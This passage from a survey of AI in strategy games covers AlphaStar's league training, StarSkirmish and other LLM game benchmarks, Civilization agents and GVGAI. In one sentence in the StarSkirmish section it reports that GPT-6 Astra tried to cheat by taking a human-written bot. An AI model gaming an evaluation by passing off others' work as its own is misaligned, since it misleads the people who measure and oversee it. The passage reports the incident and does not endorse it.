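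The team needed human games because trial and error would almost never find a good new strategy. A program that has learned to fight with ground troops will lose if it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly. To discover that aircraft can win, it would have to make thousands of correct moves in a row by chance. In a smaller experiment on one map, removing all human data cut the program's rating from 1,540 to 149, on a scale where a bot that does nothing scores 0.

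At each step AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions, each specifying what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before observing the game again. The network made these choices one after another, each depending on the ones before. For example, 300 types of action and a target grid of 256 by 256 points make nearly 20 million pairs, but a network that picks the type first and then the target has to score only about 66,000 options.

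Reinforcement learning then improved the imitator, with the result of the match as the main reward. Smaller rewards for following human strategies and a penalty for straying far from human play preserved the variety in its play. A second network estimated the chance of winning from each position to work out which decisions had helped, and during training it could also see the opponent's side of the game. In one test, programs trained with this extra view won 82% of their games against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22% for programs trained without it. AlphaStar did not need the extra view in real matches, where it played with the fog in place.

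To break the cycles, the team trained 12 programs together in a *league*, regularly saving frozen copies of them as further opponents.

| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | Itself and all past players, mostly those that beat it | To beat everyone |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents | To find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | To find strategies that nobody in the league can beat |

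The exploiters did not have to be good all-round players. DeepMind's second announcement, *AlphaStar* (October 2019), compares them to a friend who practises one particular attack to expose a training partner's flaws. The main agents then had to learn to counter such attacks. From time to time, the team reset the exploiters to the original imitator so that they would look for new weaknesses.

The league also refined fictitious self-play, which wastes many games on old versions that no longer pose a challenge. If *x* is the main agent's win rate against an old player, the league chose that player as an opponent with a probability proportional to

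(1 − *x*)^*p*,

where a larger *p* concentrates training on the hardest opponents. Take three old players that the agent beats in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With *p* = 2 the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent would play 71% of these games against the third player and only 1% against the first. An opponent it always beats would drop out altogether.

In the smaller experiments, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Agents trained by plain self-play also reached a high rating but lost more of their ability to beat earlier versions. The finished league contained about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only around 200 among the main agents alone. The cycles in the table are therefore a real feature of *StarCraft*, and league training removed most of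 them from the main agents.

The 12 agents each trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips, using nearly 17,000 chip-days in total. Each agent had 16,000 matches running at once during training. The finished player needed only one consumer graphics card to run.

AlphaStar then played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, against people who had agreed to take part. It reached Grandmaster, the highest of seven leagues, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of players. Its ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg.

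### Was its speed fair?

The first matches started an argument about speed. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar had averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and concluded that it had won through better decisions. Five days later the company added that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. An average does not show these bursts, which matter most in battle, where a few seconds of precise commands can save damaged soldiers one by one.

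The December version could also see every visible unit on the map without moving a camera. DeepMind tried a prototype that used a camera, but it had trained for only seven days, and MaNa beat it. One reader in the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) argued that the headline should have separated the 10–0 record without the camera from the 0–1 record with it. The objection was fair, though one game against a prototype is weak evidence of what a fully trained version could do.

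The later version of AlphaStar used a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. The game's counter could show up to three times as many, because selecting units, choosing a command and choosing a target may each count as an action. On that counter, AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259 actions a minute, depending on race, while human players averaged between 234 and 317. Its fastest bursts were also slower than theirs. It took about 110 milliseconds to react to what it saw, and waited another 370 milliseconds on average between observations.

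AlphaStar still had some advantages over human players. It could select any group of its units anywhere on the map, and its interface listed details that people have to remember or infer, such as how soon an enemy could fire again. TLO judged the conditions fair, but he had advised the team and co-wrote the paper. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of fairness for such matches. Their experiments suggest that speed was not the main source of AlphaStar's strength, since raising the limit on actions during training made it weaker. The researchers suspected that, with the higher limit, it refined small manoeuvres instead of learning a wider range of strategies.

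### What AlphaStar could not do

AlphaStar's skill was narrow even within *StarCraft II*. Each race needed its own network. Blizzard changed the map selection shortly before the test, and the team chose to play only on the four of the seven current maps that AlphaStar had trained on. AlphaStar played anonymously, so opponents had little chance to study it and develop a counter-strategy. The team noted that the ratings do not measure how well it would perform against opponents who faced it repeatedly. MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses in the final version.

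The program could play only *StarCraft II*. It took lists of *StarCraft* units as input and produced *StarCraft* commands, so it could not have processed a screen from *Super Mario Bros.* Vinyals and colleagues argued that their methods would work elsewhere, and league training does apply to any competitive game. But imitation needs a large archive of human play, and the strategy summaries required knowledge of *StarCraft*. A new game would therefore have required new data, a new interface and another long training run.

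### StarSkirmish: one hour to write a player

General-purpose language models, by contrast, have broad knowledge but no training as *StarCraft* players. In StarSkirmish, a test that Kai McPheeters published in September 2026, the models write a program, or *bot*, to play *Brood War*, the 1998 expansion of *StarCraft*, for them. LLM Skirmish (2026), which appeared in February, had already asked models to write code for a strategy game and revise it between five rounds. It was prompted by the odd fact that models able to complete a whole coding project in one go got lost in a cave in *Pokémon Red*.

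*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++. The model starts with a skeleton bot that only gathers minerals, the source code of three demonstration bots, and standard code for analysing maps and simulating fights. It can compile its work, play practice games and read reports on them. When the hour ends, the organiser collects whatever is in the folder. The first edition tested ten models five times each, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place.

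The second edition, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), followed in October and covered nine models. Each finished bot played 13 opponents, ten competitive bots written by people and the three demonstration bots, six times on each of three maps. That makes 234 games per bot and 1,170 per model. The score is the percentage of games won.

GPT-6 Astra came first and GPT-6.1 Sol second, at little more than a tenth of Astra's cost per run. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 all scored between 37 and 39. The order of those three isn't meaningful, because results varied far more between bots from a single model. Argon's best and worst bots were 18 points apart.

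Even GPT-6 Astra won only 7% of its games against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. Those bots took far more than an hour to develop, so a quick first draft was playing against mature software. However, the models could practise against the same 13 opponents used to score them, so the result shows how well a model can adapt a program to known rivals, which is easier than preparing for unknown ones.

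The best predictor of a model's score was the number of practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. The top three models played these opponents early, while their own bots were still losing. This may be why they did well, but better models may also both practise more sensibly and write better code. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots, so practice against the strongest opponents was not essential.

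A bot's score is evidence of a model's ability only if the model wrote the bot. Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to gain an advantage by taking a human-written bot. The second edition of StarSkirmish gives models no internet access.

McPheeters also compared the models' ranking in StarSkirmish with their ranking on other tests. He used Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, it is

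ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. With the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used general ranking that combines many tests, ρ was only 0.26. GPT-6 Astra, first in StarSkirmish, tied for fourth of the nine models on the index.

In the September edition, the scores correlated strongly with four coding benchmarks. By October, the correlation with one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, had weakened, but the scores still correlated with results on olympiad programming problems and a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. McPheeters suggests that companies may have tuned their models for the most popular tests, so that results on less familiar tests now agree better with each other.

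The data are too limited to establish this. With nine models, a ρ of 0.26 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.8. The two editions also differed in the selection of models, the software around them, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. The safer conclusion is that a general index did not predict which of these nine models would write the best *StarCraft* bot.

### Language models at the controls

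A model that writes a bot does the hard thinking before the match. It can take several minutes over a decision about scouting, and the finished program then carries out that decision frame by frame in every game, without further input from the model. But the model has to anticipate the situations the bot will face, whereas a model that plays the game itself can respond to something unexpected if it notices in time.

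Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* had models direct their armies in real time in 171 matches against each other. None played above beginner level. The best, OpenAI's Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, won all 18 of its matches with only 12.6 actions per minute, about one every five seconds. Older models tended to treat the game as turn-based and lost their bases while thinking. But less thinking did not reliably help. OpenAI's 5.6 Sol won 72% of its matches at medium effort and 61% at "xhigh", while Astra did better the longer it reasoned.

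Most research on language models in *StarCraft II* avoids the time limit by pausing the game for each decision, as Park and colleagues did in *Orak*. These studies often add a lot of extra software around the model. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025), for example, combines several specialised models under a controller.

Shen and colleagues built a system in which one model proposes a plan, another turns it into exact commands, and checkers report mistakes back. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the system won 55% of 60 matches against the built-in opponent at "VeryHard", the highest level that does not cheat. Without the planner and the checkers, the same model won fewer than 2%. Further training on its own best games raised the win rate to 73%. The model's performance therefore depended heavily on the system around it and on its training. The built-in opponent is also only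 a modest test, since DeepMind put its "Elite" setting at around the gold league, the third-lowest of seven.

Small battles are easier. *AVA* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave vision-language models, which take images as well as text, command of a few soldiers with no economy to manage. GPT-4o won 81% of its games in one basic scenario without any training for it, while the best of several reinforcement-learning programs won 27% after five million training steps. Such scenarios avoid most of the difficulty the fog creates, since there is no hidden base to find and no long-term plan to guess.

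A test can show whether the difficulty lies in the task or in the models only if people play under the same conditions. *RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in *Beyond All Reason*, a strategy game similar to StarCraft but with larger maps and armies. The game paused for every decision, and the fog stayed on in full matches. In one-on-one games, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model, won 100%, 43% and 30% of the time at three levels of difficulty, while people using the same interface won every game. Against three opponents, Gemini won 20% of games at the easiest level and none at the hardest, where people won 70%.

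The people played with the same pauses and commands, so slow answers and clumsy controls cannot explain that gap. Memory was part of the difficulty. When the team removed Gemini's notes on earlier sightings and battles, its win rate at the middle level fell from 43% to 20%.

*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning under fog more directly. It trains a small language model, StarWM, to predict what a player will see five seconds after giving a set of orders. StarWM is a learned forward model, but it works from one player's view instead of the complete state. A second model proposes an action, then keeps or changes it based on StarWM's forecast. With these forecasts, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 won 50% of its matches against the "VeryHard" opponent, up from 20%. Each condition had only 20 matches, so the difference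 is six wins.

The forecasts also added delay, raising the average wait from about 2 seconds to nearly 12 when a smaller model was making the decisions. StarWM predicted five seconds ahead, so in a live match that period would be over before the order arrived.

StarWM was good at forecasting the player's own side. Its error in placing the player's units and buildings was 3.46, compared with 8.37 for a baseline that assumed nothing would change. It did worse than the baseline on the enemy's side, with an error of 18.09 compared with 16.13. The player's orders largely determine what happens to their own side, but the enemy's next move depends on units and intentions that a single observation through the fog of war does not reveal. When Zhang and colleagues also gave the model two earlier observations, its forecasts of the enemy improved only slightly.

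## Civilization: pursuing goals over hundreds of turns

A *StarCraft* match usually ends within half an hour, while a game of *Civilization* can take several hours or even days. A decision on turn 20 may determine who wins on turn 300, and for most of the turns in between, nothing on the screen shows whether it was a good one.

### From the first city to victory

A player of *Civilization VI* starts with a settler and a warrior on a map that is almost entirely hidden. The settler founds a city, and the city's inhabitants work the tiles around it. Food makes the population grow, and production goes into one project at a time, such as a scout, a building, a soldier or another settler. New cities add research, research makes better buildings available, and better buildings make the cities more productive. After a hundred turns, a player who is keeping up has four or five cities, some trade routes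 and several neighbours, some of them unfriendly. Factories, aircraft and rockets become available much later.

The game ends when a player meets one of the conditions below. All except the score victory can happen before the final turn, which is turn 330 at the game's "quick" speed.

| Victory | How a player wins | What it needs early on |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Complete a series of space projects | Research, then heavy production |
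| Culture | Attract more foreign tourists than any rival has tourists at home | Theatres, artworks and wonders |
| Domination | Capture every rival's original capital | A strong army |
| Religion | Make one's own religion the main one in every civilization | A religion, founded before the few places run out |
| Diplomacy | Collect enough diplomatic points, many of them from votes in a world congress | Influence and good relations |
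| Score | Have the highest score on the final turn | A little of everything |

### Choosing a goal and changing it

The six goals compete for the same resources, which *SAGA* calls a "common purse". Research, diplomacy, expansion and the army all depend on what the cities produce, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. A player who spreads production evenly over all six goals will probably lose to someone who concentrates on one.

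Committing too early is risky, though. On turn 30, the player has seen little of the map and may not have met most of the rivals. A cramped starting position makes it hard to build the large economy that a science victory needs, while a weakly defended neighbour makes conquest more attractive. Players can also wait too long, since one who puts off religion until other civilizations have founded all the religions the game allows can no longer win by religion.

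A player's past investment in a goal matters only if it shortens the time still needed. Suppose a player has spent 150 turns on science and needs another 120, but could win by diplomacy in 90. If a rival will win in 100 turns, the player should switch, no matter how much earlier work that wastes. If the rival needs 200 turns, either plan will do and the player can choose the safer one. The decision depends on the rival's progress as much as on the player's own. Every rival also has six ways to win, so a player who is undefeated in war can still lose to a rival's religious victory.

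### What a distant reward is worth

Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight, so that a program prefers reaching a goal sooner. It multiplies a reward *R* that lies *t* steps in the future by a discount factor *γ* (gamma), a number slightly below 1, once for each step:

value now = *γ*^*t* × *R*.

If a program discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per turn, a victory 300 turns away counts for 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5% of its full value. A reward worth a tenth as much but only 20 turns away counts for 0.1 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.082, so the program will choose the small early reward over the victory.

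The problem gets far worse if the program counts individual actions instead of turns, as the learning agent in *CivRealm* does. With 20 actions per turn, 300 turns become 6,000 steps, and 0.99⁶⁰⁰⁰ is less than 10⁻²⁶. A discount closer to 1 would preserve the value of the victory but make the estimates noisier, because the result credited to each decision would also depend on thousands of later ones.

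Growth works in the opposite direction. If an empire's output grows by 1.5% a turn, a player who starts growing 10 turns late ends with

1 / 1.015¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

of the output that the player would otherwise have had, a loss of about 14%. The share lost is the same whether the game lasts 100 turns or 300. Ten wasted turns at the beginning therefore cost far more than ten wasted turns of saving at the end, and experienced players hurry to found their first few cities.

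Whether a program learns to invest depends on whether growth outpaces the discount on future rewards. One unit of output that grows by 1.5% a turn becomes 87 units after 300 turns. With a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, those 87 units are worth 4.3 today, so investing the unit is better than spending it now. With a factor of 0.98, they are worth only 0.2, so spending it now is better. Real empires don't grow at a constant rate, since good land runs out and wars interrupt growth, but the example shows how a small change in a training setting can reverse a strategy.

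One alternative is to create feedback during the game. The language-model agents in *SAGA* regularly set themselves measurable intermediate goals. After each game, they also write a post-mortem that traces the result to particular decisions, and they take its lessons into the next game.

### Where 10¹⁶⁶ comes from

Under generous assumptions, *CivRealm* estimates in an appendix that a player late in a game of Freeciv, the open-source relative of the *Civilization* series, has 10¹⁶⁶ possible actions per turn. People who write about *Civilization* and AI often cite this number.

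Players have relatively few options at the start. *CivRealm* gives 19,800 combinations of orders for turn 5 of a game with two settlers, two workers and an explorer, before either settler has founded a city. Multiplying the options it lists (ten per settler, eleven per worker and nine for the explorer) gives about 109,000, so the figure is only rough.

For the late game, the team imagined an empire with 100 units and 50 cities. If each unit has about ten options, the units alone allow 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. If each city has 20 things it can build, the cities allow 20⁵⁰, which the team rounds up to 10⁶⁶ (it is closer to 10⁶⁵). The product is 10¹⁶⁶. The estimate leaves out research, taxes and diplomacy, which would make it larger. But it assumes that the player chooses a new project for every city every turn, though most cities are still building the last one.

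The number of combinations depends mostly on the size of the empire. In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run*, a 2026 essay discussed below, a sample report from turn 150 shows an agent with three cities and four units, which on the same assumptions gives 10⁴ × 20³, or 80 million, combinations. Counted one at a time, even the huge empire's possible orders number only 100 × 10 + 50 × 20 = 2,000, which a computer can easily look through. The hard part is choosing orders that work well together, such as sending a settler to a place that soldiers can reach in time to protect it.

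### A program that read the manual

Early programs avoided most of this complexity. *Terra Nova* (2025), which introduces a research version of *Civilization V*, briefly reviews them. In 2010 Amato and Shani built a program that learned to choose among four ready-made styles of play in *Civilization IV*, while a hand-written controller handled the details.

In a more ambitious 2011 project, S. R. K. Branavan, David Silver and Regina Barzilay gave a program the official manual of *Civilization II* and had it play Freeciv. The manual has 2,083 sentences and a vocabulary of 3,638 words, and they didn't tell the program what any of them meant. Their full account, *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, followed in 2012.

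The program chose its moves by Monte Carlo search, playing 500 simulated continuations at each step on separate copies of the game. There are so many possible orders that 500 samples cover almost none of them, so the program needed a way to narrow the choice. A neural network picked the sentence in the manual that seemed most relevant to the current situation and predicted which of its words described an action and which described a state of the game. The program then favoured moves that matched those words. For example, if the sentence recommends building cities beside rivers, a settler standing beside a river becomes more likely to found a city there.

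The program also learned to read from the simulations. The network strengthened interpretations of a sentence that led to better results and weakened those that led to worse ones, so the program learned the language and the game together from the same feedback.

With the manual, the program won just over 65% of games against Freeciv's built-in opponent within the first 100 turns. A version without the text won 34 percentage points fewer, or about 31%. This improvement is a strong result for a program that began with no knowledge of English.

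However, the task was much narrower than a full game of *Civilization*. As *Terra Nova* notes, the team limited the game to one victory condition, so the program never had to decide which goal to pursue. The program could also test its moves in working copies of the game, an advantage Baumgarten's A* program also had in *Super Mario Bros.* And a limit of 100 turns rewards early conquest more than slow development.

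### CivRealm: good at exercises, lost in the full game

In 2024, *CivRealm* opened the whole of Freeciv to reinforcement-learning and language-model agents. The team built a reinforcement-learning agent modelled on AlphaStar and two language-model agents that used GPT-3.5. They also designed short exercises on single skills, such as finding a good site for a city, defending a city or trading technologies.

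The learning agent solved a few of the development exercises about 90% of the time. It did well when rewards came quickly but poorly when they came late. In the full game, after more than two million training steps, it had learned to raise its score by producing lots of units. As the discount calculation predicts, it favored this over founding more cities, which would have raised the score far more in the long run but lowers it at first because sending out settlers reduces the population.

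In the simpler of the two language-model systems, a separate copy of the model controlled each unit and saw only the 25 tiles around it. The other, called Mastaba, added an "advisor" that read a summary of the whole country each turn and sent suggestions to the rest of the system. Each system played 50 games on ten maps. In the illustrated example, Mastaba had explored and settled more land by turn 113 than the simpler system had by turn 210. But Freeciv sends pirates against players whose score passes a certain level. Because of its success, Mastaba's empire reached that level sooner, and it couldn't defend itself.

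GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do. The team's comparison with people is still useful. According to player statistics the team cites, people learn to play reasonably well within 23 hours, or at most four full games.

*Digital Player* (2025) narrowed the task again by limiting the models to diplomatic decisions and making conquest the only way to win. It used Unciv, an open-source remake of *Civilization V*, and connected it to the chat service Discord so that civilizations could negotiate in ordinary language.

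### Wilkinson's experiment

By 2026 language models could play a commercial *Civilization* game from beginning to end. Liam Wilkinson, who builds AI tools for governments at the Tony Blair Institute, wanted to know whether a model could stick to a plan and notice when circumstances changed. He had written a quiz of 3,497 questions on British government, on which GPT-5 scored 99.26%, and had concluded that it measured only recall. In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (June 2026), he described finding a debugging connection that the developers had left in *Civilization VI* and using it to build 76 text tools that let a model inspect the game and give orders.

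The game in the title went well for the agent for a long time. It had the strongest trade network on the map, alliances on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach. But French culture had been spreading through the world's cities for about a hundred turns without the agent noticing, and by the time it did, it had no peaceful way to stop France. On turn 305 it destroyed the city of Toulouse with two nuclear weapons. France still won, though not through the cultural victory the agent was trying to prevent.

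In another game, the agent played as India and built a large lead in science while France spread Catholicism for 76 turns. The agent had tools for tracking religion, and it had standing instructions to use them.

Wilkinson calls the common cause the *sensorium effect*, in which an agent that perceives the world only through separate requests misses whatever it doesn't ask about. A person playing the game sees the map, the notifications and the moving units all at once. The agent receives a few lines of text about its income, research and cities, and learns of an enemy soldier two tiles from its city only if it asks for a list of units that turn.

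### Twenty-three measured games

Two defeats don't show how common the problem is. *CivBench*, which Wilkinson published in September 2026 with Austin Andrews of Oxford University and four other researchers, analyses 23 complete games from April. Nineteen used an ordinary map at "Prince" difficulty, and four used a harder map where only military victory was possible. Every model received the same written guide, which included an instruction to check all six kinds of victory every 20 turns.

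| Model | Games | Wins | Defeats with no victory check in the last 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 3 of 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 4 of 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 |

All three wins were science victories on the ordinary map. The differences between models could easily be due to chance, as there were so few games, each of which costs between $31 and $229 in model fees. The models are also older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the results do not show how well the best models of December 2026 would play.

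The agents used only about 1% to 2% of their requests to monitor the overall state of the game, such as diplomacy or their rivals' progress. They checked the victory standings every 30 to 75 turns instead of every 20. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end, but in eight of them the agent didn't check during those last 20 turns.

If a threat becomes visible 60 turns before a rival wins, a player who checks every 20 turns will have at least 40 turns left to respond, while one who checks every 75 turns has a one-in-five chance of never seeing it. The agents also didn't check more often as the end of the game approached, when the danger was greatest.

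The team measured whether agents carried out their own plans as well. At the end of each turn, an agent wrote a diary entry that included concrete actions for the next five to ten turns. The researchers collected 142 of these commitments and counted how many the agent had fulfilled ten turns later, with half credit for partial fulfilment:

score = (fulfilled + 0.5 × partly fulfilled) / all commitments.

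An agent that makes ten commitments, fulfils five and partly fulfils two would score 60%. Claude scored 48%, GPT-5.4 63% and Gemini 66%. The forgotten commitments included founding a second city and checking victory progress. Allowing 20 turns to fulfil a commitment raised the combined score only from 58% to 63%, so most of the missing actions were not just late.

An agent can have a good reason for scoring low on carrying out its plans. An agent that abandons a plan to build a theatre because an army has appeared on its border is right to do so, but it still loses the point. Claude had the lowest score and won the most games, though with so few games this could easily be chance.

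### Language models as strategists in Civilization V

Another way to use a model is to give it only the large decisions. *Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this in *Civilization V*, using a popular community modification that improves the game's built-in AI. After each turn, the model receives a structured report on its own empire, the other players and everyone's progress towards victory. It chooses which victory to pursue, what to research, which policies to adopt and how aggressive to be. The built-in AI moves units and manages cities according to these instructions.

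A mid-game player may have ten cities and 50 units, and consulting a model about each of them would be slow and expensive. Because the model decided only strategy, a whole game with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B cost about 86 cents, which made it possible to play 2,327 complete games. GPT-OSS-120B directed one of the four players in 983 of them, and GLM-4.6, another open model, directed one in 425. In the remaining 919, the built-in AI made all the decisions.

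Both models kept their civilizations alive in about 97.5% of games, the same as the built-in AI. This is a large improvement on the agents in *CivRealm*, although the built-in AI handled the fighting. After adjusting for the strengths of different civilizations, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B's win rate was 2.65 percentage points lower than the built-in AI's, and GLM-4.6's was 1.61 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

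With four equal players, each should win about 25% of the time, so a gap of 2.65 percentage points would mean about 10% fewer wins. Given the reported significance level, the true difference could be anything from a deficit of about 6.5 points to an advantage of about one. The models were therefore not clearly worse than the built-in AI, and at best slightly better.

They did play differently. GPT-OSS-120B strongly favoured conquest, and a much larger share of its victories came by domination. Both models changed strategy less often than the built-in AI, and Chen and colleagues describe them as stubborn and occasionally prone to wishful thinking. Sometimes a model that was losing a war switched to a strategy meant for finishing off a beaten enemy, which hastened its own defeat.

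In April 2026, members of the same team published a benchmark also called *CivBench* but unrelated to Wilkinson's. It uses the *Vox Deorum* system and covers seven models and 307 games, with eight players per game. Because a long game produces only one winner, the researchers trained a statistical model to estimate each player's chance of winning on every turn, and rated the players using these estimates. The game's own score would have been a poor substitute because it predicts conquest well but often fails to identify players who are about to win in other ways.

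The ratings use the Elo scale familiar from chess, with the built-in AI fixed at 1,500. Kimi K2.5 reached 1,503 in its better set-up, and the best versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen 3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 came within ten points of 1,500. No model was consistently better than the built-in AI. A deliberately crippled player, which picked technologies and policies at random and left the other strategic settings at their defaults, was rated 1,339. On the usual Elo formula, its chance of finishing ahead of the built-in AI is

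1 / (1 + 10^(161/400)) ≈ 28%.

So strategy matters, but even a player with almost no strategy finishes ahead more than a quarter of the time, because the built-in AI runs the player's cities and armies competently. A model that ties with the built-in AI here has matched a set of hand-written strategic rules, but it might not be able to run an empire on its own.

### Is it the interface or the planning?

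Some of the failures in Wilkinson's games clearly came from the interface. In the game against France, he reports, the tools the agent needed to respond to the cultural threat did not work. More foresight on turn 300 would not have helped. The sensorium effect also comes partly from the interface, although people too have to open a separate screen to compare everyone's progress towards victory, and can forget to.

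The agents could have seen the victory standings with one request, and the guide specified when to make it, so the interface does not explain why they ignored their instructions. Missed warnings in the last 20 turns cannot account for most of the defeats either, because in 12 of the 20 defeats the agent checked the standings during that period and still lost. Those checks may have come too late, since stopping a cultural victory can take far longer than 20 turns, but *CivBench* does not claim that more frequent checks would have changed any result. The unfulfilled commitments are even harder to blame on perception, because the agents had written them down themselves.

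The *Civilization V* studies help separate the two explanations, since their models received the victory standings every turn without having to request them. If the sensorium effect were the whole problem, these models should have reacted to threats in time. But in the *CivBench* games run by Chen's team, most goal changes came when a player's estimated chance of winning was already low. This suggests that models can react late even when they have the information. It isn't proof, because a winning player has little reason to change goals. Changing goals often doesn't guarantee success. The built-in AI switched goals about 20 times per game, compared with two to six times for most models, and did no better than the best of them.

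In the same study, the presentation of information also affected performance. In one set-up, a weaker model first condensed the detailed reports on cities, armies and recent events into briefings. With these briefings, Qwen 3.5 gained 75 rating points and Kimi K2.5 gained 67, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 99. The gap between the crippled player and the built-in AI is only 161 points, so changing how a model receives the same underlying facts can make more than half as much difference as having a sensible strategy.

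An experiment could better separate failures caused by the interface from failures of planning. The same model would play from the same saved positions of *Civilization VI*, receiving the victory standings automatically every 20 turns in some games and only on request in others. If automatic reports produced many more wins, the main obstacle would be the interface, and if the agents read the reports and still lost, it would be planning. People could also play through the 76 text tools, much as Kim and colleagues had people play *Beyond All Reason* through the models' interface. If they also overlooked French missionaries for 76 turns, the agent's mistake would look less like bad planning.

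## General Video Game AI: a competition played on unseen games

AlphaStar and the program that won the first Mario competition could each play only one game. A high score in one game doesn't show whether the program's method is general or whether its designers fitted it to that game, as happened in the car-racing contest that Togelius watched. The General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competition began in 2014. Its founders wanted to make such game-specific engineering impossible, as Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018) explain in *General Video Game AI*. Competitors submit their programs first, and the organisers then run them on games the competitors have never seen.

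### Three frameworks for many games

Two other frameworks already tested programs on many games. In the General Game Playing competition, which Michael Genesereth started in 2005, the program receives the full rules of each game in a logic language. For example, one rule of noughts and crosses states that a symbol holds a column if it fills all three cells. The Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare and Michael Bowling developed in 2012, runs games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. The table is based on Togelius's comparison of the three frameworks.

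| | General Game Playing | Arcade Learning Environment | GVGAI (planning contest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Turn-based, mostly like board games | Several dozen commercial Atari games | Small 2D arcade and puzzle games |
| What the program receives | The exact state, as logical facts | The screen image and the score | A list of objects and their positions |
| Rules | Supplied in full | Not supplied | Not supplied |
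| Forward model | The program can build one from the rules | Usually none | Supplied |
| New games | For each competition | None, the collection is fixed | Ten for each competition |
| Preparation | Time to analyse the rules | Usually long training on the test game itself | One second |

Each framework leaves out part of the problem. A General Game Playing program never has to discover the rules. An Atari program must interpret pixels, but it can train on the test game for as long as its developers like. A GVGAI program has almost no time to prepare, but it can try out moves in a simulator.

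Language models can now work directly from the rules used in General Game Playing. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the rules of 35 games and asked them to predict the next state from the current state and the players' moves. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro was completely correct 96% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 31% of the time. But a model that uses its own predictions as a forward model needs many correct answers in a row. If mistakes are independent, a model that is 96% accurate per step has about a 66% chance of predicting ten steps in a row correctly (0.96¹⁰).

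Search methods can also be general without being strong. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to repeatedly rewrite the code of a tree-search program, and selected versions that did well across 50 training games. With 50 milliseconds per move, the resulting programs ranked above AlphaZero's search rule in 62% of 19 held-out games and in 70% of 360 computer-generated games. Engines built for a single game still beat them almost every time at medium and high settings. Against the engines' easiest settings, the general programs scored at most 7% in chess and 10% in Go on a small board, but 32% to 41% in Othello. Improving the search makes better use of the game knowledge a program has but does not add to it.

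### Atari: one network for each game

In 2015 DeepMind reported in *Nature* that neural networks had learned to play many Atari games, including *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, from the screen and the rewards alone. This was a major advance because nobody had programmed in what the coloured shapes meant. The same training method worked for many games, but as Togelius pointed out, each network needed more than a month of game time and could play only the game it had trained on.

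Testing a network on its training game also makes it hard to tell skill from memorisation. The Atari 2600 has no random number generator, so the same button presses at the same moments produce the same playthrough. In principle, a program could score well by memorising a fixed sequence of presses.

A later contest within GVGAI shows that a network may keep little of its skill when the level changes. In 2018 the organisers published two levels of each of three games for training, kept three more levels of each secret, and provided no forward model. One of the example programs was a deep Q-network (DQN), the type of network DeepMind had used for Atari. On one game it scored 61.5 on a secret level that closely resembled a training level, but −1 and 0.3 on the other two. OLETS, a search program that the organisers ran with a forward model for comparison, scored 41.7, 48.6 and 3.1 on the same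 three levels. The third level was evidently hard for both programs, but only the network did badly on the second. The rules had not changed, so the network had probably learned the layout of its training levels more than the game.

Training on more varied levels is one remedy. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe an experiment in which a generator built a new level for every attempt and slowly raised the difficulty as the network improved. The network learned skills less tied to particular levels.

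### A complete game in a few lines

New games take little work to create in GVGAI because designers write them in a short text format, the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). A description has four parts. The sprite set lists the types of object, the interaction set gives the effect of each collision, the termination set defines winning and losing, and the level mapping assigns a character to each type of object. In this invented example, the player collects gems and avoids a ghost that wanders at random.

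```
BasicGame
  SpriteSet
    wall   > Immovable
    gem    > Immovable
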